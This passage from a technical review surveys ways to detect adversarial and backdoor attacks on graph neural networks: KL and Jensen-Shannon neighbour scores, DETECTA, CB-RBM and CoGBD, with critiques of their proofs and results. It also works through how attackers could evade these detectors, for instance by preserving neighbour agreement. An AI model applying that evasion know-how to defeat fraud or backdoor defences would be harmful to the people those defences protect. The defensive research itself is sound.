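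The cosine did poorly on Bayram and Cordy's combined score, which is the share of attacked nodes caught, at a threshold set for 5% false alarms, multiplied by the share of clean nodes that still pass after 20 steps of simulated drift (ordinary change over time). It scored 0.17 on a graph of 153,000 Ethereum wallets, where the learned detector scored 0.94, and 0.57 on a graph of 11,000 Reddit users, where the detector scored 0.88. The combined score doesn't show whether the cosine missed attacks or raised too many false alarms under drift. Its lower score on the wallet graph makes sense, because honest wallets have an average adjusted cosine of only 0.30 with their context, compared with 0.68 for honest Reddit users, which leaves much less room for an attack to lower it.

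### Divergence between predicted classes

Comparing the class probabilities that a trained GNN assigns to linked nodes avoids the problem of common words, because a classifier gives little weight to words that don't help it distinguish the classes. This comparison also works on graphs without features, as long as the classifier can learn from the links.

Zhang, Khan and Coates (2019), in *Comparing and Detecting Adversarial Attacks for Graph Deep Learning*, used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two sets of class probabilities p and q it is

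D(p‖q) = Σ p(c) · ln( p(c) / q(c) )

where the sum runs over the classes c. The divergence is zero when p and q are identical, and it becomes large when q gives a low probability to a class that p considers likely. Zhang, Khan and Coates computed two scores from it:

- prox1 is the average divergence D between a node and each of its neighbours.
- prox2 is the average divergence D between pairs of the node's neighbours, leaving out the node itself.

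High values mean disagreement, so the alarm goes off above a threshold instead of below it. Two invented nodes in a graph with classes A and B show the difference:

| Node | Own probabilities (A, B) | Neighbours' probabilities (A, B) | prox1 | prox2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | 0.9, 0.1 | one at 0.9, 0.1 and one at 0.8, 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Disagreeing | 0.4, 0.6 | two at 0.9, 0.1 and two at 0.1, 0.9 | 0.53 | 1.17 |

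The disagreeing node originally belonged with the first two neighbours, and an attacker added the other two. Its divergence from an original neighbour is 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.1) = 0.75. Its divergence from an added neighbour is 0.31, and the average over all four is 0.53. The node's own prediction has moved between the two groups, so it is not very far from either. The groups are much further from each other, which is why prox2 is higher. In their experiments, Zhang, Khan and Coates found that prox2 detected attacks better than prox1.

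Both scores fall again if the attacker adds far more neighbours than necessary. Suppose the target has one original neighbour at (0.9, 0.1) and nine added ones at (0.1, 0.9), and its own prediction has moved to (0.1, 0.9). Then prox1 is 0.18 and prox2 is 0.35, because the attacker added most of the neighbours, and these agree with each other and with the target. Nodes with few original links are therefore easy to attack, and the attack is easy to hide by adding more neighbours.

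prox2 is undefined for nodes with a single neighbour, such as papers 7 and 8 in the eight-paper graph. It also takes a lot of computation at well-connected nodes. For a node with 100 neighbours, prox1 requires 100 divergences and prox2 requires 9,900, unless the defender samples the pairs.

Zhang, Khan and Coates fitted a normal distribution to the logarithms of unattacked nodes' scores and set the alarm threshold where it predicted the false positive rate they wanted. With a false positive rate below 15%, they detected between 77.5% and 88.5% of Nettack's targets on Cora, Citeseer and Polblogs. The Polblogs result is notable because Jaccard pruning cannot work there. However, a 15% rate is high if a person has to investigate each alarm, since 2,500 clean nodes would produce 375 false alarms.

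They suspected that the attacks were detectable because Nettack's conditions for staying unnoticed apply to the whole graph and not to the target's neighbourhood. An attack with a local condition might be harder to detect.

### Testing one node or a whole group

Two years later, Zhang, Regol and colleagues (2021), in *Detection and Defense of Topological Adversarial Attacks on Graphs*, proposed another threshold test for single nodes and added a test for groups of nodes. Xu and colleagues describe the 2021 approach as using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. For two nodes it is

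JS(p, q) = ½ D(p‖m) + ½ D(q‖m), where m is the average of p and q

The main practical difference is that Jensen–Shannon divergence has an upper limit of ln 2, or 0.693, while KL divergence has none. For two nodes with predicted class probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the KL divergence is 1.76 and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.37. If the classifier becomes more confident, at (0.999, 0.001) and (0.001, 0.999), the KL divergence rises to 6.89 but the Jensen–Shannon divergence only to 0.685. One very confident neighbour can therefore dominate an average of KL divergences, which is a drawback because GNNs sometimes make confident but wrong predictions for clean nodes.

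In the comparison by Xu and colleagues on four citation graphs, the 2021 test detected Nettack attacks with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.90, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 for the older KL score.

The group test answers a different question, namely whether a given set of nodes as a whole looks tampered with. It is a kernel two-sample test, which compares the suspected nodes with a reference set. Such tests commonly use the maximum mean discrepancy, and Xu and colleagues name it as the basis of this one:

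MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are from the suspected set, y and y′ are from the reference set, and the kernel function k is large when its two inputs are similar. If the two sets come from the same distribution, members of different sets are about as similar as members of the same set, and the terms nearly cancel. To judge whether a value is too large to be due to chance, an analyst can shuffle the nodes between the two sets many times and count how often the recomputed value is at least as large.

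A group test can find attacks that are too weak to detect at any single node. Suppose the alarm threshold is 0.7, clean nodes mostly score around 0.1, and 20 suspected accounts all score around 0.5. The single-node test flags none of them, but the group test would very likely reject the hypothesis that they are a random sample of clean nodes, because 20 such scores together are much less likely than one. However, someone has to choose the group beforehand, and a positive result doesn't show which members the attacker has tampered with.

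Zhang, Regol and colleagues illustrated the practical use of their method on a real Bitcoin transaction network. Financial investigations suit a group test because an investigator may already have a list of accounts that seem connected.

Two-sample tests can also compare an entire graph before and after an attack. *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes how researchers have judged how noticeable an attack is by applying the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to node degrees and node-level homophily. A defender would need a clean version of the graph to use this method, and would also need class labels for the homophily test.

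### Neighbours that pull towards two classes

Xu and colleagues based their detector, DETECTA, on the same pattern that makes prox2 work. After an attack, a node's original neighbours pull its prediction towards its old class, and the added neighbours pull it towards the attacker's class. DETECTA measures how strongly the neighbourhood splits between these two classes.

Measuring a split between two classes is different from measuring disagreement in general. Suppose one node has three neighbours in class A and three in class B, and another has six neighbours in six different classes. If a one-hot vector represents each neighbour's class, the total variance is 0.50 for the split neighbourhood and 0.83 for the scattered one, so the scattered one ranks as more suspicious. prox2 would also rank it higher if every pair of classes were equally far apart, because all pairs of neighbours in the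 scattered neighbourhood belong to different classes, compared with only 60% in the split one.

But an attacker who wants a particular wrong label adds neighbours from one class, so the split neighbourhood is more likely to have been attacked. DETECTA therefore uses only the variance along the first principal component, the direction in which the neighbours differ most. This variance equals the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the neighbours' features. It is 0.50 for the split neighbourhood and 0.17 for the scattered one, so the neighbourhood more likely to have been attacked has the higher value.

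The features that go into the covariance matrix are not the GNN's final outputs. Message passing makes linked nodes more alike, so it blurs the very difference that the detector is looking for. Xu and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They train a linear two-layer GCN on the graph, using the small set of known labels.
2. They apply its weights to each node's own features, without any averaging over neighbours, to get class probabilities for every node.
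3. From each neighbour of the node they are checking, they start ten random walks of three steps. The walks favour nodes that contribute most to the neighbour's predicted class.
4. They add up the probabilities along each walk, with weights of 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51 for the three steps, and average over the ten walks.
5. They compute the variance score from the results.

The walks use a neighbour's wider community to make up for noise in its own features. Against Nettack on Citeseer, two-step walks raised the AUROC from 0.825 without walks to 0.881. Replacing the walks with ordinary GCN averaging gave 0.812. The running time grows linearly with the number of nodes and edges.

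The tests covered four citation graphs and five attacks. Nettack, FGA and IG-JSMA attacked 40 chosen targets, making as many changes for each target as it had neighbours. DICE and Mettack changed 5% of all edges. DICE disrupts the graph's communities, and Mettack is an untargeted poisoning attack by Zügner and Günnemann. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the four graphs. "Similarity version" is an alternative form of DETECTA.

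| Attack | Average Jaccard | KL score | 2021 test | Variance score | Similarity version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| FGA | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| IG-JSMA | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| DICE | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Mettack | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

One of the two forms of DETECTA came first in 19 of the 20 combinations of graph and attack. Averaged over the attacks, the variance score ranged from 0.82 on Cora to 0.87 on Pubmed. Three general anomaly detectors, not designed for attacks on GNNs, averaged about 0.62.

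The values for DICE and Mettack are lower partly because of how Xu and colleagues defined a victim. For these attacks, they counted every node whose neighbourhood had changed, whether or not its label was now wrong. This includes a well-connected paper with one new link, which is hard to detect with any agreement score.

The similarity version deserves some suspicion despite its good results. It builds a matrix of similarities exp(−0.01 · distance²) between the neighbours' features and takes the largest eigenvalue as the score. Because the factor 0.01 is so small, even neighbours from opposite classes have a similarity of at least about 0.84. The score is therefore always close to the number of neighbours, and disagreement lowers it slightly. A node with eight evenly split neighbours scores at least 7.4, one with eight identical neighbours scores 8, and one with four identical neighbours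 scores 4.

If Xu and colleagues ran the published formula with the published setting, this version mostly measures how many neighbours a node has. That would still work against their targeted attacks, because an attacker who adds as many edges as the target already has doubles its degree. Xu and colleagues say that targeted attacks tend to choose many high-degree nodes and that the version does better on these. A plain count of neighbours would therefore be a useful baseline for this version. The variance score doesn't have this problem.

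Indirect attacks were much harder to detect. When Nettack could only change edges at least two steps away from the target, the AUROC of the variance score was between 0.58 and 0.71, and no other method exceeded 0.73. The attack adds none of the target's own neighbours, so any disagreement has to come from changes in what surrounds them.

DETECTA also has an optional first step that is useful on its own as an agreement score. It compares the node's predicted probabilities with those it would have if all its edges were deleted, and takes the largest difference. In the eight-paper graph, this would pick out paper 7, whose label changes from neural networks to theory without its link. A comparison of predicted classes misses this paper. In a test with Nettack on Citeseer, restricting the variance score to the 60% of nodes with the largest differences improved detection further.

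### How poisoning corrupts the predictions

After a poisoning attack, the predictions that these scores compare may be wrong, though how much this matters depends on the attack. Nettack makes only a few changes near one target and leaves nearly all other predictions as accurate as before, so the target's neighbours still provide a reliable comparison.

Mettack instead changes edges across the graph to spoil the training. According to *Revisiting Graph Adversarial Attack and Defense from a Data Distribution Perspective*, nearly all changes in poisoning attacks are around the training nodes. Those nodes determine the classifier's weights, and the classifier applies the same weights to every node, so it can misclassify nodes far from any changed edge.

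This lowers the scores at attacked nodes. In the earlier example, the disagreeing node had two original neighbours at (0.9, 0.1), two added ones at (0.1, 0.9), and a prox2 of 1.17. If poisoning makes the classifier less sure about the original neighbours, moving their predictions to (0.6, 0.4), prox2 falls to 0.43 even though the edges haven't changed. Meanwhile, wrong predictions scattered among unattacked nodes raise those nodes' scores. The two score distributions move closer together, and no threshold separates them well.

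The threshold may also be too high in practice. Zhang, Khan and Coates fitted theirs to training nodes that they knew were unattacked. A real defender doesn't know which training nodes are clean, and in a poisoning attack the training nodes are the most likely to have altered edges. The high scores of attacked nodes would raise the threshold, so the detector would miss more attacks.

Zhang, Khan and Coates found that under Mettack, prox1 had an AUROC of 0.65 on Cora and 0.61 on Citeseer, while prox2 had 0.72 on Cora and 0.73 on Citeseer.

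Raw features avoid this problem because they involve no training, but average Jaccard similarity had an AUROC of only 0.59 under Mettack, so avoiding the problem doesn't help much on its own. The variance score reached 0.86, even though it also uses weights learned from the poisoned graph. This may be because it applies those weights to each node's own features, which keeps the altered edges from making neighbours look alike. The evidence for this is mixed. When Xu and colleagues gave the KL score the same walk-based features on Citeseer, its AUROC under Mettack rose from 0.59 to 0.80, but that of the 2021 test fell from 0.70 to 0.59.

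A defender who trusts an older copy of the graph can train a classifier on that copy and use it to score the current graph. This avoids much of the problem because the attacker has not influenced the classifier's weights, but the scores become less accurate as the graph changes.

It is also unclear how well these scores work on larger graphs. The largest citation graph in these tests has about 20,000 nodes, and *Exploiting Global Graph Homophily for Generalized Defense in Graph Neural Networks* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) still described defending graphs of real-world scale as largely unresolved. Feature similarity and prox1 should scale well because they need only one or two calculations per edge, while prox2 needs sampling at large hubs.

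For a graph whose honest neighbours are mostly alike, the scores compare as follows:

| Score | What it needs | What raises an alarm | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard or cosine along an edge | Features | Links between nodes with little in common | Added neighbours that share common words with the target |
| GNNGuard weights | Features and the GNN it protects | Neighbours much less similar than the node's other neighbours | A single dissimilar neighbour, unless the pruning step cuts it |
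| Cosine with the context | Features | A node unlike the average of its neighbours | Attacks on graphs where honest nodes also have low values |
| prox1 | Class predictions | A node whose prediction differs from its neighbours' | A node whose label has already moved to match its neighbours' |
| prox2 | Class predictions and at least two neighbours | Neighbours that disagree with each other | Targets whose added neighbours far outnumber the honest ones |
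| Kernel two-sample test | A suspected group and a clean reference group | A group that differs as a whole from the reference | Attacks outside the chosen group, and which members of it are victims |
| Variance score | Features, links and some labels | Neighbours split between two classes | Most indirect attacks, and additions spread over many classes |

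## Learning what normal agreement looks like

All the scores described so far define agreement in advance as an honest node's resemblance to its neighbours, in its features or predicted class. But honest nodes can relate to their neighbours in other regular ways. In a payment network, a shop receives thousands of payments while each of its customers makes only a few. The cosine between a shop's features and its context may therefore be low for every shop. A model fitted to ordinary accounts can learn this pattern and flag only the shops whose customers look unusual for a shop.

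Learning can also help when agreement does mean similarity. In *Truncated Affinity Maximization*, Qiao and Pang (2023) scored each node by its average cosine similarity to its neighbours. They were looking for abnormal nodes in general, such as fraudsters, rather than attacks on a classifier. With raw features, the score did not separate normal from abnormal nodes well on two common datasets. They attributed this to irrelevant features and to abnormal nodes that link to others like themselves.

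They solve this by training a GNN to produce new features that make linked nodes as similar as possible. Most nodes are normal, so this mainly raises the scores of normal nodes. A second training term makes unlinked nodes less similar, since otherwise the GNN could give every node the same features. They also delete edges between dissimilar nodes during training, so that message passing doesn't make abnormal nodes look like their normal neighbours.

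### Choosing the nodes to learn from

A defender can train on the whole graph and rely on the normal majority, or train only on nodes believed to be normal.

Training on the whole graph lets abnormal nodes influence the model. Bei, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Guarding Graph Neural Networks for Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection*, describe two ways this happens. Message passing hides abnormal nodes by giving them some of their normal neighbours' features. A model trained to reconstruct the observed graph also learns to reconstruct the abnormal nodes in it. Their method adds one network that receives only the features and another that receives only the links. These capture information that features and links don't share, so that the GNN can mainly learn what the two have in common.

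Training only on normal nodes requires a sample that covers all kinds of them. Ai, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-supervised Graph Anomaly Detection via Robust Homophily Learning*, found that normal nodes vary widely in homophily, and that existing methods tend to misclassify the less homophilous ones as abnormal. Their method learns how strongly to average over neighbours. Each layer takes the difference between a node's features and its neighbourhood average, multiplies it by a learned number k, and subtracts the result from the node's features. When k = 1, the layer averages as an ordinary GCN does. When k = 0, the node keeps its own features, and a negative k increases its difference from its neighbours.

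*Mitigating Homophily Disparity in Graph Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that abnormal nodes have a much smaller share of same-class neighbours than normal nodes do. Some of that gap comes from unequal class sizes alone. If 3% of nodes are abnormal and edges are random, the expected share is about 3% for abnormal nodes and 97% for normal ones. This makes it easy to overestimate how much abnormal nodes disagree with their neighbours, and the gap doesn't imply that their features disagree.

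### The Context Boost score

CB-RBM, which Bayram and Cordy built to detect injection attacks, trains only on nodes presumed legitimate. Its inputs are a node's features x and context c, the mean of the neighbours' features after the sign correction described earlier.

The model is a restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), a small neural network that assigns an energy to every input. Training lowers the energy of inputs that resemble the training data, so a high energy indicates an unusual input. The network has a layer of hidden units, each of which is either on or off. In a standard RBM, hidden unit j receives an input fⱼ = wⱼ·x + bⱼ from the node's features, where wⱼ and bⱼ are learned. CB-RBM adds a second input from the context:

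qⱼ = (Uⱼ·c) × σ(Gⱼ·c)

Uⱼ and Gⱼ are also learned. The function σ returns a number between 0 and 1 and acts as a gate, so the model can learn to shut out contexts that look like noise. Summing over all the on–off states of the hidden units gives the free energy:

F(x, c) = ½‖x − b‖² − Σⱼ softplus(fⱼ + qⱼ), where softplus(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ)

The Context Boost (CB) is the amount by which the context lowers the free energy:

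CB(x, c) = Σⱼ [ softplus(fⱼ + qⱼ) − softplus(fⱼ) ]

The squared term cancels, so a wallet with extreme but honest activity doesn't get a low score just for being far from average. Four invented cases with a single hidden unit show how the rest behaves:

| Input from features, f | Input from context, q | Context Boost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.89 |
| −2 | 2 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 2 | −2 | −1.43 |

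A given context adds more to the score when the features activate the same unit, which is how the score measures consistency. But a unit with a positive context input adds at most that input, and a unit with a negative one always lowers the score, so the features only determine how much of the context counts. CB-RBM therefore mainly tests whether a node has the kind of context that honest nodes have. Bayram and Cordy swapped features and contexts between nodes, and the results were consistent with this. An account with no links scores zero, whether or not it is honest.

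Bayram and Cordy train the model with contrastive divergence. The network reconstructs each training node from its hidden units, then adjusts its weights to give the real node a lower energy than the reconstruction. Training takes less than ten minutes per dataset on one GPU. The detector flags a node if its Context Boost is lower than that of 95% of a held-out set of presumed legitimate nodes, which sets the false positive rate at about 5%.

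In practice, the presumed legitimate nodes would be accounts that nobody has reported after some waiting period. The experiments instead used nodes labelled benign in the datasets. Bayram and Cordy are right that the detector was trained without labelled fraudsters, but its main results come from a pool with fewer hidden fraudsters than most defenders would have. They test contaminated pools separately.

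### What the separation theorem assumes

Bayram and Cordy prove that honest nodes have a higher average Context Boost than attacked ones, under five assumptions:

1. Honest nodes have a positive average cosine with their sign-corrected context, as they did on both test graphs.
2. Some hidden units regularly receive positive input from both the features and the context of an honest node. After training, 97 of 256 units met this condition on the wallet graph, and 122 of 128 on Reddit.
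3. Features and contexts have a bounded average squared length.
4. The attacker's context gives hidden unit j an average positive input of at most ρ₁‖Uⱼ‖M. M is the bound on the length of contexts, and ρ₁ is smaller than the cosine in assumption 1.
5. On honest nodes, the gains from the units in assumption 2 exceed the losses from all units by at least γ per hidden unit, where γ is positive.

In the proof, assumption 5 makes the honest average at least γN, where N is the number of hidden units. Since no unit contributes more than its positive context input, assumption 4 limits the attacked average to ρ₁ūMN, where ū is the average of ‖Uⱼ‖. The gap is at least (γ − ρ₁ūM)N. This bound is positive only if ρ₁ūM is less than γ, which the theorem adds as a further condition.

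The argument depends mostly on assumption 5, which is close to assuming outright that honest nodes score highly. The assumption is still useful because a defender can check it without any examples of attacks. The final condition is harder to check because it depends on the attacker's context. Bayram and Cordy report that assumption 5 holds for both trained models, but they give no value for γ and don't show that the final condition holds.

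The guaranteed gap grows with the number of hidden units, but the spread of the scores can grow just as fast, so a larger model doesn't necessarily detect attacks better. On Reddit, the combined score (detection multiplied by stability under drift) for the hardest attack fell from 0.81 to 0.33 when the model grew beyond 128 units.

A gap between averages also doesn't limit the number of errors unless the scores are concentrated enough. For a threshold halfway between the averages, the theorem's corollary gives

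FPR ≤ 4 × variance of honest scores / gap²

With a gap of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 100, the false positive rate is at most 4%. With a standard deviation of 600, the bound is 144%, which rules out no possible rate. Bayram and Cordy acknowledge that their bounds can be vacuous. The upper limit on variance that their assumptions guarantee is 8,300 times the measured variance on the wallet graph and 237,000 times on Reddit, so the evidence that the detector works has to come from the experiments.

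### Four simulated attacks on wallets and Reddit users

The wallet graph has 153,477 Ethereum wallets, of which 1,127 have a phishing label, and 38 features such as transaction counts and volumes. The Reddit graph has 10,984 users, of whom 366 received bans. Its 73 features describe the language of each user's posts and the user's position in the graph. Bayram and Cordy simulated four attacks:

- **Isolated Injection** combines a fraudster's features with a context of random noise.
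- **Feature Camouflage** combines an honest node's features with the same kind of noise.
- **Sybil** links a node with a fraudster's features to 50 decoys, which all link to each other and have nearly the same features as honest nodes.
- **Relation Camouflage** links a node with a fraudster's features to the ten honest nodes that have the most links.

The table gives AUROC, then TPR at a threshold set for 5% false positives. "Plain cosine" is the cosine between a node and its sign-corrected context. Context-MLP is a small network that predicts a node's features from its context and uses the prediction error as its score. GAD-NR reconstructs each node's neighbourhood. Only XGBGraph trains on labelled fraudsters, using 932 on the wallet graph and 166 on Reddit.

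| Graph and attack | CB-RBM | Plain cosine | Context-MLP | GAD-NR | XGBGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallets, Isolated Injection | 0.999 / 100% | 0.830 / 19.5% | 0.971 / 81.5% | 0.997 / 100% | 0.999 / 99.3% |
| Wallets, Feature Camouflage | 0.999 / 100% | 0.841 / 23.1% | 0.961 / 77.4% | 0.994 / 100% | 0.989 / 93.2% |
| Wallets, Sybil | over 0.99 / at least 88% | 0.672 / 15.9% | 0.976 / 90.3% | 0.601 / 0% | 0.999 / 99.7% |
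| Wallets, Relation Camouflage | 0.976 / 96.8% | 0.709 / 13.3% | 0.934 / 54.9% | 0.820 / 12.3% | 0.997 / 99.9% |
| Reddit, Isolated Injection | 0.994 / 97.2% | 1.000 / 100% | 0.995 / 100% | 1.000 / 100% | 0.593 / 0% |
| Reddit, Feature Camouflage | 0.996 / 98.2% | 1.000 / 100% | 0.993 / 100% | 1.000 / 100% | 0.593 / 0% |
| Reddit, Sybil | 1.000 / 100% | 0.905 / 71.5% | 0.981 / 97.0% | 0.910 / 55.5% | 0.618 / 0% |
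| Reddit, Relation Camouflage | 0.973 / 88.2% | 0.889 / 71.5% | 0.954 / 69.0% | 0.773 / 11.5% | 0.641 / 2.5% |

These figures explain the plain cosine's poor combined scores. On the wallet graph it misses most attacks, even without drift. On Reddit it catches most attacks and beats CB-RBM on the two with random contexts, but it raises too many false alarms once the data drift. Learning therefore helps most where honest nodes only weakly resemble their context, or where the attacker has built a plausible context.

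CB-RBM is the only method in the table that does well in every row, but it isn't always the best. XGBGraph, trained on 932 labelled fraudsters, is better at detecting Relation Camouflage on the wallet graph, and GraphSAGE, a standard GNN trained on the same labels, is slightly better than CB-RBM there too (AUROC 0.986). On Reddit, XGBGraph is barely better than guessing. Bayram and Cordy attribute this to the shortage of labels. Another likely reason is that the supervised methods learn from real fraudsters with real neighbourhoods, and the test attacks replace or alter those neighbourhoods.

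The noise contexts also make two of the attacks unrealistically easy to detect. An attacker who links to random wallets gets an average of real wallets as a context, not random numbers. A noise context with 38 features has a root-mean-square length of √38, or 6.2, compared with 23.5 for the honest wallets' contexts. A few very large contexts may account for much of that difference, but length alone could still help a detector. This doesn't apply to Reddit, where the two lengths are 8.5 and 7.8.

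A harder test scores the real phishing wallets and banned users in their own neighbourhoods. On this test, CB-RBM's AUROC was 0.84 on the wallet graph and 0.54 on Reddit, which is close to guessing. Bayram and Cordy designed it for newly injected nodes, whereas these accounts already had real connections. Other detectors show a similar gap. *BOND* (2022), a benchmark of methods for finding unusual nodes, found that many deep graph-based methods detected artificial outliers well but were useless on naturally occurring ones. The best unsupervised AUROC it reported on a Reddit dataset was 0.62. The near-perfect figures in the table therefore apply to the simulated attacks and do not estimate how much existing fraud the detector would find.

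### Finding backdoors by reconstruction

In a backdoor attack, the defender has to train on a graph that already contains the attack. CoGBD, by Pan and Chen, looks for nodes that a model cannot reconstruct well from their neighbourhoods. They call the similarity between a node's features and its neighbours' combined features the node's feature homophily. With cosine similarity and a mean over the neighbours, this is the cosine with the context, without the sign correction. Attacked targets averaged only slightly lower than clean nodes on Cora, but trigger nodes can be much further from normal:

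| Average cosine with neighbours | Cora | Pubmed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean nodes | 0.177 | 0.265 | 0.320 | 0.835 |
| GTA triggers | −0.117 | −0.046 | −0.106 | −0.101 |
| DPGBA triggers | 0.069 | 0.004 | −0.103 | 0.091 |
| UGBA triggers | 0.158 | 0.202 | 0.277 | 0.800 |

UGBA makes its trigger nodes resemble the targets they attach to, which nearly closes the gap in neighbourhood agreement. DPGBA makes each trigger node look like a typical node of the graph, but such a node may still not fit its neighbours.

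The negative cosine similarity on Cora also suggests a simpler check. Cora's features are zeros and ones that record whether each word occurs, and two such vectors cannot have a negative cosine. Unless preprocessing shifted the features, some GTA triggers must contain negative feature values, which a defender could find without comparing neighbours.

CoGBD has two stages. In the first, a two-layer GCN compresses each node and its surroundings into a short vector. One decoder uses this vector to predict the node's features x, and another uses it to predict the neighbours' combined features m. The node's error is

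e = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖m − m̂‖² + β‖x − m̂‖²

where x̂ and m̂ are the predictions and α and β are weights set by the user. The last term compares the node with its predicted neighbourhood and so measures feature homophily most directly. By default, CoGBD treats the 3% of nodes with the largest errors as suspicious. It assumes that suspicious nodes without a label are triggers and deletes their edges, and that suspicious nodes with a label are targets.

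The second stage trains a new classifier on the remaining graph. The training objective rewards fitting ordinary labels and penalizes fitting the labels of suspected targets, because the attacker probably chose those labels. A suspicion score between 0 and 1 adjusts each node's weight, so that doubtful cases have less effect than clear ones.

Two inconsistencies in Pan and Chen's description affect implementation. They describe the suspicion score as higher for nodes with larger errors, but a minus sign in their printed formula makes it lower. They also write m as a sum over neighbours in one place and describe it as a mean in another. A mean is safer because a sum would give well-connected nodes larger errors.

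### Fewer successful backdoors, but many false alarms

The attack success rate is the share of triggered test nodes that the classifier assigns to the attacker's class. Pan and Chen tested four attacks on four graphs. Without a defence, the success rate was between 92.7% and 100%. With CoGBD, it was 7.3% for SPEAR on Pubmed and below 3% in the other 15 cases. Accuracy on clean nodes was never more than one percentage point below that of an undefended GCN, and was often higher.

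Fixed similarity rules did much worse. Deleting edges between dissimilar nodes lowered GTA's success rate to 22% or less but left UGBA's at 93% or more because UGBA's triggers resemble their targets. RIGBD, a defence that looks for nodes whose predictions change when edges are deleted at random, worked against the three attacks with trigger nodes but not against SPEAR, which adds no edges.

CoGBD can stop an attack without finding the target nodes, so the low attack success rates aren't evidence that it detects those nodes accurately. When Pan and Chen lowered the flagged share from 3% to 1% on OGB-arxiv, CoGBD found none of UGBA's target nodes. The attack still failed completely, because CoGBD found all the trigger nodes and cut their edges.

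Many of CoGBD's flags are also false. The OGB-arxiv training graph has about 135,500 nodes, so flagging 3% produces about 4,060 suspects. SPEAR has only 565 targets there and no trigger nodes. Even if CoGBD finds every target, it also flags about 3,500 clean nodes, or six out of every seven flags. It also flags 3% of the nodes in a graph that nobody has attacked. These false flags do little harm when a flag only reduces a node's influence on training, but would be a serious problem if each one led to an investigation.

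A fixed share can also be too small. On Cora, 3% of the training graph is about 69 nodes, while an attack with 40 targets and three trigger nodes per target involves 160. Pan and Chen report finding 80% of UGBA's targets and 71% of its trigger nodes on Cora, about 117 nodes in total, so they must have flagged more than 3%. A defender who doesn't know the size of the attack has no obvious way to choose the share.

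### Does every effective backdoor lower agreement?

Pan and Chen state as a theorem that any effective backdoor attack gives backdoored nodes a lower average feature homophily than clean nodes. Their proof begins by assuming that the clean nodes' average is at least as high as the whole graph's. If every node is either clean or backdoored, this assumption already implies that the backdoored nodes' average is no higher than the clean nodes', because the whole graph's average lies between the two. For example, if 95 clean nodes average 0.18 and 5 backdoored nodes average 0.12, the whole graph averages 0.177.

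The rest of the proof is meant to show that the attack causes the difference. For attacks that add trigger nodes, it simply assumes that the new links lower the target's similarity to its neighbours. For attacks on features, it assumes that moving the target's features towards the attacker's class moves them, on average, away from the neighbours' features. That is plausible when the neighbours belong to another class, but the attacker can make other changes at the same time. The proof assumes that these don't raise the similarity, on the grounds that an attacker who cares only about success has no incentive to raise it.

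An attacker who wants to avoid detection has an incentive to choose changes that preserve a node's agreement with its neighbours. Suppose the neighbours' mean is (1, 0) and the direction that favours the attacker's class is (−1, 1). Adding (−1, 1) to the node's features lowers their inner product with the neighbours' mean by 1. If the attacker also adds (1, 1), which is perpendicular to the attack direction, the total change is (0, 2). This favours the attacker's class just as much but leaves the inner product unchanged.

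The proof measures homophily with this inner product, while the experiments use the cosine. If the node started at (1, 0), its cosine would still fall, from 1 to 0.45. Features that the classifier ignores, like the eight common words in the earlier example, could also limit that fall.

The theorem therefore describes attacks that are not designed to preserve agreement. The measurements are better evidence than the proof. Like the targets, trigger nodes had lower average agreement than clean nodes in every combination of attack and graph that included trigger nodes. However, none of these attacks was designed to match a node's whole neighbourhood.

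### A lower average is not enough to identify a node

Whether a detector can tell individual nodes apart depends on how widely their cosines vary around the average, which is only 0.18 for clean papers in Cora. Pan and Chen do not report this variation. Suppose the cosines follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every group. With a threshold that flags 5% of clean nodes, the averages on Cora would then give these results:

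| Group | Average cosine | AUROC | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA triggers | −0.117 | 0.98 | 90% |
| GTA targets | 0.133 | 0.62 | 11% |
| UGBA triggers | 0.158 | 0.55 | 7% |

All three groups have a lower average cosine than clean nodes, as the theorem predicts, but a threshold on the cosine would reliably find only the GTA triggers. If the standard deviation were 0.02, the same averages would give an AUROC of 0.94 and a TPR of 70% for the GTA targets. Measuring more nodes makes the averages more precise without reducing the overlap between the groups.

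CoGBD nevertheless found all of GTA's targets on Cora, so its reconstruction error must depend on more than the cosine. One likely source of the extra information is the GCN encoder, which mixes the features of unusual trigger nodes into the vectors of their targets, making those targets harder to reconstruct. When Pan and Chen removed the homophily term from the error on OGB-arxiv, the attack success rate rose to 23% for GTA, 54% for UGBA and 79% for DPGBA, but stayed at zero for SPEAR. The other two terms were enough to stop SPEAR, even though its targets have by far the lowest feature homophily on that graph.

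## Graphs whose honest neighbours disagree

Treating disagreement with neighbours as suspicious makes sense only if unattacked nodes mostly agree with theirs. On other graphs, the check can fail in three ways: unattacked nodes may already have such low agreement scores that an attack hardly changes them, the attack may raise the score, or attackers may resemble their neighbours more than honest nodes do. The fix depends on which of these is happening. A detector that gives unattacked nodes low scores needs a more informative score, while one facing attacks that raise agreement should flag high scores instead of low ones.

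### Little room for the score to fall

In the Snap Patents sample, h is 0.134 and the average patent has about five links. If each link independently has a 13.4% chance of joining two patents of the same class, 49% of patents with five neighbours have no neighbour in their own class. The node-level homophily of these patents is zero and stays zero when an attacker adds a neighbour from another class. On Cora, where h is 0.804, the same calculation gives 0.03% of papers with five neighbours.

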